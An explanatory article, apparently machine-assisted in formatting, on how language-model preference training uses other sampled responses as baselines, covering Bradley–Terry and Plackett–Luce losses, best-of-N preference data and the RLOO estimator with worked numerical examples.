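# Using other sampled responses as baselines when learning from preferences

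## What does it mean to judge a response against others to the same prompt?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but almost anybody can choose between two answers. A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so running the same prompt several times gives different responses. Each response is a *candidate*, and the K candidates sampled for one prompt form a *group*. Many training methods judge each candidate by comparing it with the rest of its group.

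Suppose someone asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and samples four answers. Answer A explains that sunlight is a mixture of colours and that air scatters the blue part more than the red, so blue light reaches the eye from every direction. B gives the same explanation but uses the terms "wavelength" and "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining either. C says only that air scatters light, which is true but doesn't explain why the sky is blue. D wrongly says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea.

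To score a response out of ten, a marker needs a standard and has to hold it steady from one prompt to the next, whereas ranking A above D requires only those two responses. One marker might give A an eight, or a nine if they aren't saving the top marks for an answer with an experiment in it. A second marker who never goes above seven could disagree with the first about every score and still rank all the responses in the same order.

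*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of chatbot evaluation, makes the same argument, and its experts agreed well when choosing between pairs of dialogues (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators made aesthetic judgments both by rating on a five-point scale and by comparing. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Comparisons brought individual rankings somewhat closer to the consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

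Language models acting as judges show a similar pattern. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) had eight models grade responses in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5, either one at a time or with both responses to a prompt shown together. It derived a win, loss or tie verdict from the grades instead of asking the models which response was better. Showing both responses together raised the share of correct verdicts by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points (for GPT-4.1, from 42% to 59%). Adding three graded examples to the prompt, without the other response, barely changed that share.

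One problem with scoring responses separately is that two responses can get the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge scoring responses from 0 to 100 gave equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. When asked directly which response was better, the same judge chose one 98% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

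A forced choice produces a winner even when neither response is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined pairs of responses whose separate scores from two small GPT models differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. The judges still named winners, and on many questions the winner changed when the researchers asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that an assertive, wordy or flattering style swayed pairwise verdicts more than absolute scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) traced the advantage of comparison to where scores landed on the scale. Once the researchers corrected for that, comparison ordered the papers no better than rating did. So comparison mostly helps with inconsistent scoring, and protects much less against a judge's poor preferences.

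### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

A typical entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, the response somebody preferred and the one they rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these labels like the answers in a mathematics dataset, because reasonable annotators disagree and some reward wrong answers for sounding confident. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every response in a comparison, including the preferred one, can be wrong and the label can still be useful for training.

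A *reward model* turns the choices into numbers. In its usual form it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward r, for a prompt and a response. What connects rewards to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how probable each choice is:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answers A, B, C and D about the sky have rewards of 3, 1, 0.5 and −2, then A beats B with probability σ(3 − 1), or about 0.88. B beats C with probability 0.62, and A beats D with probability 0.99. When two responses have equal rewards, each wins with probability 0.5.

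Training looks for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. For each pair it reduces the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). If the annotator chose A over B, the loss at the rewards above is 0.13 and little changes. If she chose B, the loss is 2.13, and the next training step pulls A's reward down and B's up. (Developers who have a ranking of the whole group can use losses built for ranked sets.)

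People's preferences may not fit the formula. If annotators overall prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three rewards can reproduce their choices, because r_A would have to be greater than itself. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the target of training is then the closest set of preferences the formula can express. "Closest" means having the smallest average KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developers chose to compare.

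### Why only differences within a prompt count

Now add 100 to all four rewards. A has 103 and B has 101, and the probability that A beats B is σ(103 − 101), still 0.88. The same goes for any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt x and on nothing else:

σ((r_A + c(x)) − (r_B + c(x))) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Every prompt can have its own c(x), which comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this as a well-known gap in what such models specify. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, conclude that rewards should not be compared across prompts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Suppose the reward model gives 2 to an answer about tax law and 3 to A, which answers the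 sky prompt. Subtracting 5 from every reward on the sky prompt would put the tax answer ahead, yet the altered reward model would fit all the recorded preferences exactly as well, so the two scores don't show which answer is better.

Some developers fix the constant by convention, shifting the rewards so that they average zero for every prompt. To estimate that average, they need rewards for a sample of responses to the prompt. The basic reason for using other responses as references is that a reward of 3 means little without another reward for the same prompt to compare it with.

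### From rewards to a training signal

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of *policy*. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters θ so that well-scored responses become more probable. Then the loop starts again. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for this, follows the gradient

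∇J(θ) = E[(r(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)].

J is the average reward, E is an average over sampled prompts and responses, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π_θ(y | x) makes y more probable. The bracket in front of this term sets how far to move, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The number b(x) is the *baseline*, and the reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*.

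A policy that can write only two responses, A and B, illustrates why we subtract a baseline. It has a single parameter θ and writes A with probability σ(θ), which is currently one half. The direction term is +½ when the policy writes A and −½ when it writes B. A positive update to θ makes A more probable.

| Rewards of A and B | Subtracted from the reward | Update after A | Update after B | Average update | Variance |
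|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | nothing | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 103 and 101 | nothing | +51.5 | −50.5 | 0.5 | 2,601 |
| 3 and 1 | 1, a rough guess | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 1 | 2, the average reward | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | the response's own reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true gradient is 0.5. *Variance* is the average squared distance of single updates from their own average, so it measures how much an update depends on which response happens to be sampled. If nothing is subtracted from the rewards, sampling B makes B more probable because its reward is positive, and training favors A only because A's larger updates outweigh B's over many samples. Adding 100 to both rewards makes single updates about a hundred times too large, with half of them in the wrong direction, but their average is still 0.5.

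*Bias* is a gap between the average update and the true gradient. The first four rows have none. The last row has no variance either, and teaches the policy nothing. What went wrong there is that the subtracted number changed with the response. A baseline that is the same whichever response the policy writes does no such harm: in the example it adds −½b to the update half the time and +½b the other half. Lambert gives the general result, that E[b(x) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)] = 0, which follows from the fact that probabilities add up to one. (Zero variance is a quirk of having two equally likely responses. With a real policy a good baseline removes some of the variance and leaves the rest.)

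Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the constant c(x) to the rewards does not change which policy is best, but the second row of the table shows how it can affect training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the default algorithm for this kind of training, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards. This network also has to learn the constant for every prompt. Wu and colleagues prove that two reward models that represent the same preferences can therefore produce different PPO updates from the same starting point.

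The other candidates come from the same policy and the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same c(x). The leave-one-out baseline is the mean reward of all the other candidates in the group, and subtracting it cancels c(x) without a learned estimate of it.

### Reward models, judges and what they cost

The reward model described so far is a *scalar reward model*, which outputs one number and no explanation. A language model can also judge responses in writing. A *pointwise judge* assesses a single response and ends with a score, such as the 1-to-10 score in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026). A *pairwise judge* reads two responses and says which is better. A *listwise judge*, in the definition *EvoRS* (2026) uses, reads the whole set at once and returns a ranking or a selection of the best.

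*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-offs between pairwise, listwise and pointwise judging. Pairwise judges pick up fine differences, but training a policy requires a score for each response, so the verdicts have to be converted into scores. Listwise judges can return scores directly, though a response's score may shift when the other responses in the list change. Pointwise judging avoids both problems, provided the judge can score well.

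A model acting as a judge often can't tell which response fits the prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles for each task, then worded the prompt so that only one fitted. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, ranked the fitting response first in 37% of cases when it judged all four together and in 20% when it scored them separately. Picking at random would give 25%. Zhou and Li count a tie as an error, which probably explains how separate scoring could do worse than chance. The best scalar reward model they tested ranked the fitting response first in 49% of cases.

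It is less clear whether scalar models beat judges in general. Lambert writes that judges tend to score lower than scalar models on reward-model benchmarks. Song and colleagues collect mixed results. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and the pairwise judge J1-Qwen-32B score about the same on RewardBench, an early benchmark (93.8 and 93.6), but the judge leads by 90.3 to 67.3 on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle changes in content.

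The methods differ more sharply in how many *judge calls* they need. A judge call is one run of a judge, on one response or on one pair in one order. Marking four candidates separately takes four calls, while comparing every pair takes six. For K candidates, the number of pairs is K(K − 1)/2, as *Think Before You Score* (2026) also counts it. Running each pair in both orders, to check that the verdict doesn't depend on which response came first, doubles the number of calls. With 16 candidates, separate marks take 16 calls and pairs take 120 or 240.

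Scoring K candidates separately takes O(K) judge calls, so doubling the number of candidates doubles the calls. Comparing all pairs takes O(K²) calls, so doubling the candidates requires about four times as many. A listwise judge needs only one call for a group of any size, which *RewardAnything* (2025) cites as an advantage, although its input grows with each candidate.

Developers can compare responses to the same prompt at two points. When they train the reward model, one ranking of K responses gives a preference for every pair among them. When they train the policy, they turn the scores or verdicts on a fresh group of responses into an advantage for each one. They can compare at either point without comparing at the other. For example, a scalar reward model trained only on pairs still scores each new response alone, and developers make those scores usable across prompts by subtracting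 a baseline afterwards.

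## How do several ranked responses train a scalar reward model?

A labeller who ranks the four answers about the sky in the order A, B, C, D also settles six pairs: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. The labeller reads only four answers to do this, whereas judging six separate pairs would mean reading twelve. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this saving when they built InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they describe a team of about 40 contractors and a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts. Each prompt had four to nine ranked responses, which give 6 to 36 pairs.

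### The all-pairs loss

Number the candidates from best to worst and write r_1, …, r_K for their rewards. The InstructGPT loss for one prompt is

L = −(1 / [K(K − 1)/2]) Σ_{i<j} log σ(r_i − r_j).

Each term is the Bradley–Terry loss for one pair, and the fraction in front turns the sum into an average. Lambert explains what the averaging is for: without it, prompts with more responses would dominate training. A prompt with nine responses would weigh six times as much as a prompt with four, since it has 36 pairs against six. (The averaging also has a cost, which is that a ranking of nine counts no more than a ranking of four, though the labeller did more work for it.)

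When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the rankings it had seen at the expense of new ones. This happened because every response belongs to K − 1 pairs. With nine candidates, the same text can appear in up to eight batches, each causing a separate update. A network with six billion parameters can start to memorise that text and how it ranked, so one pass over the pairs behaves like several passes over the responses. The team had already found that repeating the data made the model overfit.

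Ouyang and colleagues addressed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element, so that all the comparisons involving a response feed into one update. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, excluding ties. They report much better validation accuracy but give no figures comparing the two versions.

Keeping the pairs together also saves computation. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and one response, so K responses need only K forward passes. Each of the K(K − 1)/2 loss terms is then computed from the difference between two of these rewards. Nine responses take nine passes, while running the network separately on both members of all 36 pairs would take 72.

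The team split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other in about 73% of cases, so disagreement between people accounts for much of the remaining error. Before training the policy, the team shifted all rewards by the same amount so that responses written by labellers averaged zero. Because the shift is the same for every prompt, it does not determine each prompt's separate constant c(x).

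### The gradient on one candidate's score

The derivative of −log σ(z) is σ(z) − 1. Take candidate k, and leave out the averaging factor to keep the numbers simple. Every candidate j ranked below k contributes σ(r_k − r_j) − 1 to the gradient, and every candidate i ranked above k contributes σ(r_k − r_i). In both cases the σ term is the probability the reward model currently gives to k winning that pair. Adding up,

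∂L/∂r_k = Σ_{j≠k} σ(r_k − r_j) − (number of candidates ranked below k).

The gradient for candidate k's score is the number of wins the model predicts for k minus the number k got. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a candidate's score rises if it won more often than predicted.

With the rewards from the earlier example (3, 1, 0.5 and −2), the predicted number of wins is 2.80 for A, 1.69 for B, 1.38 for C and 0.13 for D. In the ranking, their actual wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The gradients are the predicted wins minus the actual wins, or −0.20, −0.31, 0.38 and 0.13. The largest changes go to B and C, whose rewards were closest together. The gradients always sum to zero because one candidate's win is another's loss. Rankings within a prompt therefore cannot push all its rewards up or down together, just as adding the constant c(x) to every reward does not change the predicted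 wins.

### Ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. It describes a labeller who first picks the best of all K candidates, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains. At each stage the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r, which gives

P(ranking) = Π_{s=1}^{K−1} e^{r_s} / (e^{r_s} + e^{r_{s+1}} + … + e^{r_K}).

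The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With two candidates, there is only one choice to make, so the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

An untrained reward model that gives all four answers the same score shows how the two losses differ. Each answer has a predicted one-half chance of winning each of its three pairs, so the all-pairs gradient with respect to its score is 1.5 minus its number of wins. Under Plackett–Luce, each remaining answer has a one-quarter chance of being picked at the first choice, one-third at the second and one-half at the third.

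| Answer | All pairs | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Plackett–Luce total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.75 | – | – | −0.75 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.67 | – | −0.42 |
| C | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.33 | −0.5 | +0.08 |
| D | +1.5 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.5 | +1.08 |

A wins three separate comparisons under the all-pairs loss, worth half a point each, but only one four-way choice under Plackett–Luce, after which it is removed. D remains at every stage and loses all three choices, so the largest change in the last column is the decrease in D's score. C loses two choices and wins one, and these effects nearly cancel.

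Reversing the ranking changes the sign of every number in the all-pairs column, but not in the Plackett–Luce column, because picking the best response first and picking the worst first are different processes with different probabilities. The Plackett–Luce formula as written doesn't fit someone who ranks by removing the worst response, then the next worst, even if they end up with the same order.

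### Why six pairs are not six votes

If a ranking places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C, so the pairwise comparisons it implies are not independent. Four responses form six pairs, which could be judged independently in 64 ways, but there are only 24 possible rankings. Nine responses form 36 pairs, which could be judged in about 69 billion ways, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings.

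Pairs that share a response also share any error in judging it. A labeller who can't stand the word "wavelength", which B uses, will mark B down in all three of its pairs. Even without such quirks, the pairs are correlated. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and ranked at random. A comes first in a third of the orders and beats B in half of them, so if A beat B, the chance that A also beat C is two thirds. With nine equally good candidates, the variance of one candidate's number of wins is more than three times what eight independent comparisons would give. Anyone who treats the 36 pairs as independent will be far too confident in the fitted rewards.

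This overconfidence doesn't push the fit towards the wrong rewards, at least if Plackett–Luce describes the labellers. Under that model, the chance that A ranks above B is σ(r_A − r_B) whatever else is on the list, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) proves that the best Bradley–Terry fit to the split-up pairs therefore has the same parameters as the true ranking model. Splitting does lose precision.

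Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two approaches for rewards that are a linear function of fixed features, with rankings that follow Plackett–Luce. They prove that both converge to the true rewards, and that with enough data the full ranking likelihood has the lower variance. They then simulated between 10 and 500 rankings with random three-dimensional features. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its lead was larger with nine candidates than with four. (Their guarantees for finite data point the other way, with a factor of K⁴ appearing only in the bound for the full likelihood, but they put this down to a loose proof.)

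The full likelihood's advantage over splitting rankings into pairs is modest when the candidates are close in quality. If all of them are equally good, splitting gives about 6% higher variance with four candidates and about 14% higher with nine. A reward model's mistakes about what people want could easily outweigh a difference of that size. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh proved benefits for longer rankings under Plackett–Luce, but got better empirical results, with less computation, by splitting the same rankings into pairs. It also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that when preferences are nearly certain, small changes in some of them can greatly alter what either model predicts for other comparisons, but Plackett–Luce is less sensitive than the pairwise model.

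Zhu and colleagues also show that, with either loss, a reward model can fit its comparisons well and still overrate a response that rarely appeared in them. They construct a case with four possible responses where always choosing the one with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. Lowering the reward estimates for rarely seen responses fixes this problem. InstructGPT's penalty for straying from the original model, which Zhu and colleagues cite, is a similar approach.

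### Keeping only the best and one other

Many developers sample K responses and have a judge pick the best instead of ranking them all. They then pair the best response with either the worst or a random one of the rest. The resulting pairs are called best-of-N preference data, where N is the same as K here.

What reward does a Bradley–Terry model learn from such pairs? Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, start from a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same sampling model, independent of the group that produced the winner. In their general work on pairwise data, Pukdee and colleagues had shown that when the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other, the Bradley–Terry formula fits the data exactly. The reward is then the logarithm of how much more often a response turns up as chosen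 than as rejected:

r(y) = log [P_best(y) / P_base(y)] + c(x).

P_base is the distribution the sampling model draws from, and P_best is the distribution of the best of K draws. F(y) is the probability that a draw from P_base is no better than y, so a response better than 90% of the others has F = 0.9. If each individual response is improbable, P_best(y) is close to K · F(y)^(K−1) · P_base(y), and the learned reward is about (K − 1) log F(y) plus a constant.

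The learned reward puts responses in the right order, but the distances between them depend on K. For K = 4, a response at the 90th percentile leads one at the median by 1.76, and the model gives it an 85% chance of winning. For K = 16, the lead is 8.8 and the chance is above 99.9%, even though nobody's opinion of the two responses has changed.

The logarithm also spreads out the rewards at the bottom of the scale. With K = 4, moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 2.08 to the reward, while moving from the 80th to the 90th adds only 0.35. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a second, independent group, the reward becomes about (K − 1) log [F / (1 − F)], and both moves add 2.43. A developer who uses the size of these rewards to train a policy is therefore training it partly on a side effect of how the pairs were made.

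In practice both responses come from the same group, so the formula no longer holds. If the judge makes no mistakes, as Pukdee and colleagues assume, the chosen response is always the better one. The loss then keeps falling as the gaps between rewards widen, so no finite set of rewards is optimal, and the result of training depends on the limits of the reward model. If rewards are bounded, however, the learned gaps approach those of the simplified case as K grows. The bound on the discrepancy shrinks as 1/(K − 1) when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the worst one.

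### How large should the group be?

Increasing the group size K widens the gaps between rewards roughly in proportion to K, so a reward model can rank the responses correctly even when its estimates are rough. But a larger group also narrows the range of comparisons, because nearly every pair comes to include one of the few best responses. If the rejected response is always the worst, the data approach a single comparison between the best and worst responses. Pukdee and colleagues define *connectivity* as a measure of how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter at test time, and show that it can shrink exponentially as K grows.

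They conclude that developers should use a large K when preference labels are scarce. When labels are plentiful, they recommend a small K and using the saved generation to produce more pairs. On synthetic data, the best K fell as the dataset grew. With 8,192 or more pairs, K = 2 matched or beat every larger K, and at 131,072 pairs it beat K = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

The results on real prompts were less clear-cut. Pukdee and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad preference dataset, sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used an existing reward model to choose the best ones. Larger groups of responses gave higher accuracy on small datasets. With more data, smaller groups matched them but never did better. Using the worst response as the rejected one worked better than using a random one when data was limited, and made little difference otherwise.

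Training on 2,048 pairs with K = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with K = 2. The first dataset has a quarter as many labels, but twice as many responses to generate (32,768 against 16,384), and annotators must read all of those responses to find the winners. If the judge compares two responses at a time, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, or 30,720 for the whole dataset, against 8,192 for K = 2. (Pukdee and colleagues give a figure of about log₂ K comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which has K − 1 matches.) The advice to use large groups when labels are scarce therefore holds where people can spot the best of many responses at a glance, as they perhaps can with images, and is much weaker for long texts.

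The sampling model matters as well as K. The gap between two responses grows with the share of samples whose quality lies between theirs, so developers can widen the gaps they care about by changing what they sample. On a safety dataset, where the reward model must separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, Pukdee and colleagues got their clearest improvement by including more low-scoring responses in groups of four, while including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy. Extra high-scoring solutions also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics, where the sampling model was already strong and the useful contrast was between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

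### The best against all the rest

A compromise is to pick the best candidate and pair it with each of the others, which gives K − 1 pairs without ranking the others against each other. When four candidates have equal scores, the winner's gradient is −1.5 and each loser's is +0.5, twice the values in the first-choice column of the table above.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) tested this scheme outside language in *RENEW*. They trained world models, networks that predict what happens next in an environment, on preferences about which predicted step was more realistic. A program with access to the game's true rules supplied the preferences. With a fixed budget of 10,000 pairs, K = 2 gave the lowest error in all three environments. The error mostly rose as K increased to 8, from 1.29 to 2.03 on a sliding-tile puzzle and from 0.079 to 0.222 on Sokoban, a box-pushing game.

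The amount of training also changed with K, so this is weaker evidence for independent pairs than it looks. Each update used 64 groups, and therefore 64(K − 1) pairs, so the label budget allowed 156 updates at K = 2 and only 22 at K = 8. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the worse results at large K to the smaller number of updates. Their budget also put large groups at a disadvantage by counting a pick of the best of eight as seven labels, although it is a single choice. RENEW takes most of its comparisons from situations where the world model is least certain. A baseline that chose situations at random, with its batches enlarged to hold the same number of pairs, got worse in much the same way as K rose, reaching 1.94 on the sliding-tile puzzle and 0.215 on Sokoban at K = 8. We therefore can't tell from this test whether a model learns less from pairs with a common winner than from independent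 pairs. Finding out would require runs with the same number of updates for every K.

### Multi-candidate losses on the policy itself

Some methods skip the reward model and apply the ranking loss directly to the policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al.) does this for pairs. It replaces the learned reward with β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), where π_ref is the policy before training, β sets how far the new policy may move from π_ref, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Z(x) is very hard to compute, but like c(x) it cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards.

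The partition function Z(x) cancels for whole rankings too. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) puts the DPO reward into the Plackett–Luce formula, where the numerator and denominator of each choice probability contain the same factor from Z(x). A policy can therefore learn from a ranking of K responses without a separately trained reward model.

A policy can produce far more candidates than it is practical to include in one loss, and many of them will be near-duplicates. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, sampled 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with an existing reward model. They kept the highest-scoring response, y₊, together with a small set S of rejected ones, and trained the policy on

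L = −log [e^{s₊} / (e^{s₊} + Σ_{j∈S} e^{s_j})], with s_i = log π_θ(y_i | x) + α(r_i − r̄).

Here r_i is the reward of response i, r̄ is the mean reward of the selected responses, and α sets how much the rewards count. The loss has the form of the first Plackett–Luce choice, in which one response is chosen over several others that are not ranked among themselves. Its gradient pushes the chosen response up and divides an equal downward push among the rejected responses in proportion to e^{s_j}, so those the policy is most likely to write get most of it. The mean r̄ has no effect because it appears in every term of the fraction and cancels, as Z(x) does. If α is positive and two rejected responses are equally probable, the gradient pushes the one with the higher reward down more strongly.

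That leaves the choice of S, for which Gupta and colleagues tried three rules. *Bottom-k* takes the lowest-scoring responses, which may all be bad in the same way. *Coreset* groups the responses into clusters of similar meaning and takes the lowest-scoring one from each. *Opt-Select* looks for the set S that minimises

Σ_i e^{r̄ − r_i} · min_{j∈S} d(i, j),

where d(i, j) is the distance in meaning between two responses and r̄ is now the mean over all the samples. The weight e^{r̄ − r_i} is large for bad responses, so the rule tries to have a member of S close to every bad response. Gupta and colleagues prove this choice optimal under the assumption that making one response improbable also holds down the probability of its neighbours. The exact search is expensive, so they also offer a cheaper one that swaps responses in and out of S, with a cost at most five times the minimum.

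They compared the rules with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no π_ref, trained on the best and worst response for each prompt.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
| SimPO, best against worst | 47.6% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| Bottom-k | 50.8% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

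The first two columns are win rates against other models, and the third is a score out of ten. All three versions of AMPO beat SimPO on every benchmark, but they differ from it in both the loss and the number of rejected responses, so the table doesn't show which of the two helped. Bottom-k and Coreset use the same loss and differ only in which responses they reject. Coreset's more varied rejections raised the win rate by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. The results have no error bars. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so each win rate on it has a standard error of about two points, and Coreset's lead over Opt-Select, the rule with the optimality proof, could be due to chance.

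## How do the rewards of other responses become a baseline?

Suppose a reward model assigns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 to four candidates for one prompt. The leave-one-out baseline for the candidate with reward 6 is the mean of the other three rewards, which is 2, so its advantage is 6 − 2 = 4.

*Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) used this baseline to train a model on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The baseline needs no extra samples because the other samples are already in the batch, where each also contributes its own gradient. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models* (Titsias and Shi, 2021) traces the estimator to a 2014 paper by Salimans and Knowles. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models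 trained on human preferences, where it is usually called RLOO, for "REINFORCE leave-one-out".

### The estimator and why it is unbiased

Draw K candidates y_1, …, y_K independently from the policy, with K at least 2, and write r_i for the reward of y_i. The baseline and advantage of candidate i are

b_i = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j and A_i = r_i − b_i.

Write d_i for the direction term ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) from the REINFORCE formula. The gradient estimate for the prompt is the average over the group:

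ĝ = (1/K) Σ_i A_i d_i.

Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, so every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage. PPO's second network, by contrast, makes a new prediction after each token.

To check for bias, average one candidate's contribution over all the groups the policy might produce. The average splits into two parts:

E[A_i d_i] = E[r_i d_i] − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} E[r_j d_i].

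The first part is the REINFORCE gradient with no baseline, which is already correct, so we need to show that every term in the second part is zero. Given the prompt, y_i and y_j are independent draws. Knowing y_i therefore doesn't help to predict r_j, and the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[r_j d_i] = E[r_j] · E[d_i].

The average direction term is zero, because ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and so

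E[d_i] = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The second part is zero for every candidate, so averaging over the group leaves the true gradient. The argument uses the independence of the other samples only once, to separate r_j from d_i. b_i doesn't have to be close to the policy's average reward, since a poor estimate of that average adds variance but no bias.

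The earlier policy, which writes A or B with equal probability for rewards of 3 and 1, shows what happens without independence. Its true gradient is 0.5, and its direction terms are +½ for A and −½ for B. With K = 2, half of all groups contain the same response twice, so both advantages are zero and the estimate is 0. The other half contain one of each, with advantages of +2 for A and −2 for B, which gives an estimate of 1. The average over all groups is 0.5, which equals the true gradient.

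Now suppose the developer always samples two different responses, to avoid wasting samples on duplicates. Every group then contains A and B, and every estimate is 1, twice the true gradient. If the policy wrote A 90% of the time, the true gradient would be 0.18 but the estimate would still be 1, so no fixed factor can correct the bias. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, derive weights that remove it. They also point out that when every response is improbable, as with long texts, duplicates hardly ever occur and the two kinds of sampling give similar estimates.

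The same step of the proof can fail when a judge scores all the responses in the group together. If the score of y_j depends on y_i, r_j is no longer independent of d_i, even though the policy sampled the two responses separately.

### When the samples come from a slightly different policy

The proof also assumes that the responses come from the policy being trained. In large training systems they often don't, because one program generates the responses while another computes the gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The program generating the responses may also use weights that are a few updates old. Developers correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

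With exact weights, the average weighted direction term is still zero, so the proof still holds. But a few responses can get enormous weights, so developers usually cap them. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that capping brings back the problem of the arbitrary constant, so adding 100 to every reward changes the average update. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant if each response has a single weight. If each token has its own capped weight, subtracting only the mean reward generally leaves a bias, and developers also need to subtract the average of the weighted direction terms.

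Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) describes a new RLOO trainer in a widely used software library. The trainer ignored responses whose probability appeared to have changed too much since generation. Rounding errors alone made it discard 20 to 40% of each batch, compared with about 3% for PPO. This is because RLOO applied the check to whole responses, over which small errors can add up, while PPO applies it to single tokens.

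### An average of pairwise differences

There are K − 1 other candidates, so we can move r_i inside the average:

A_i = r_i − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (r_i − r_j).

A candidate's advantage is its average lead over the others.

| Reward | Mean of the others | Leads over the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/3 | −1, −2, −5 | −8/3 |
| 2 | 10/3 | 1, −1, −4 | −4/3 |
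| 3 | 3 | 2, 1, −3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |

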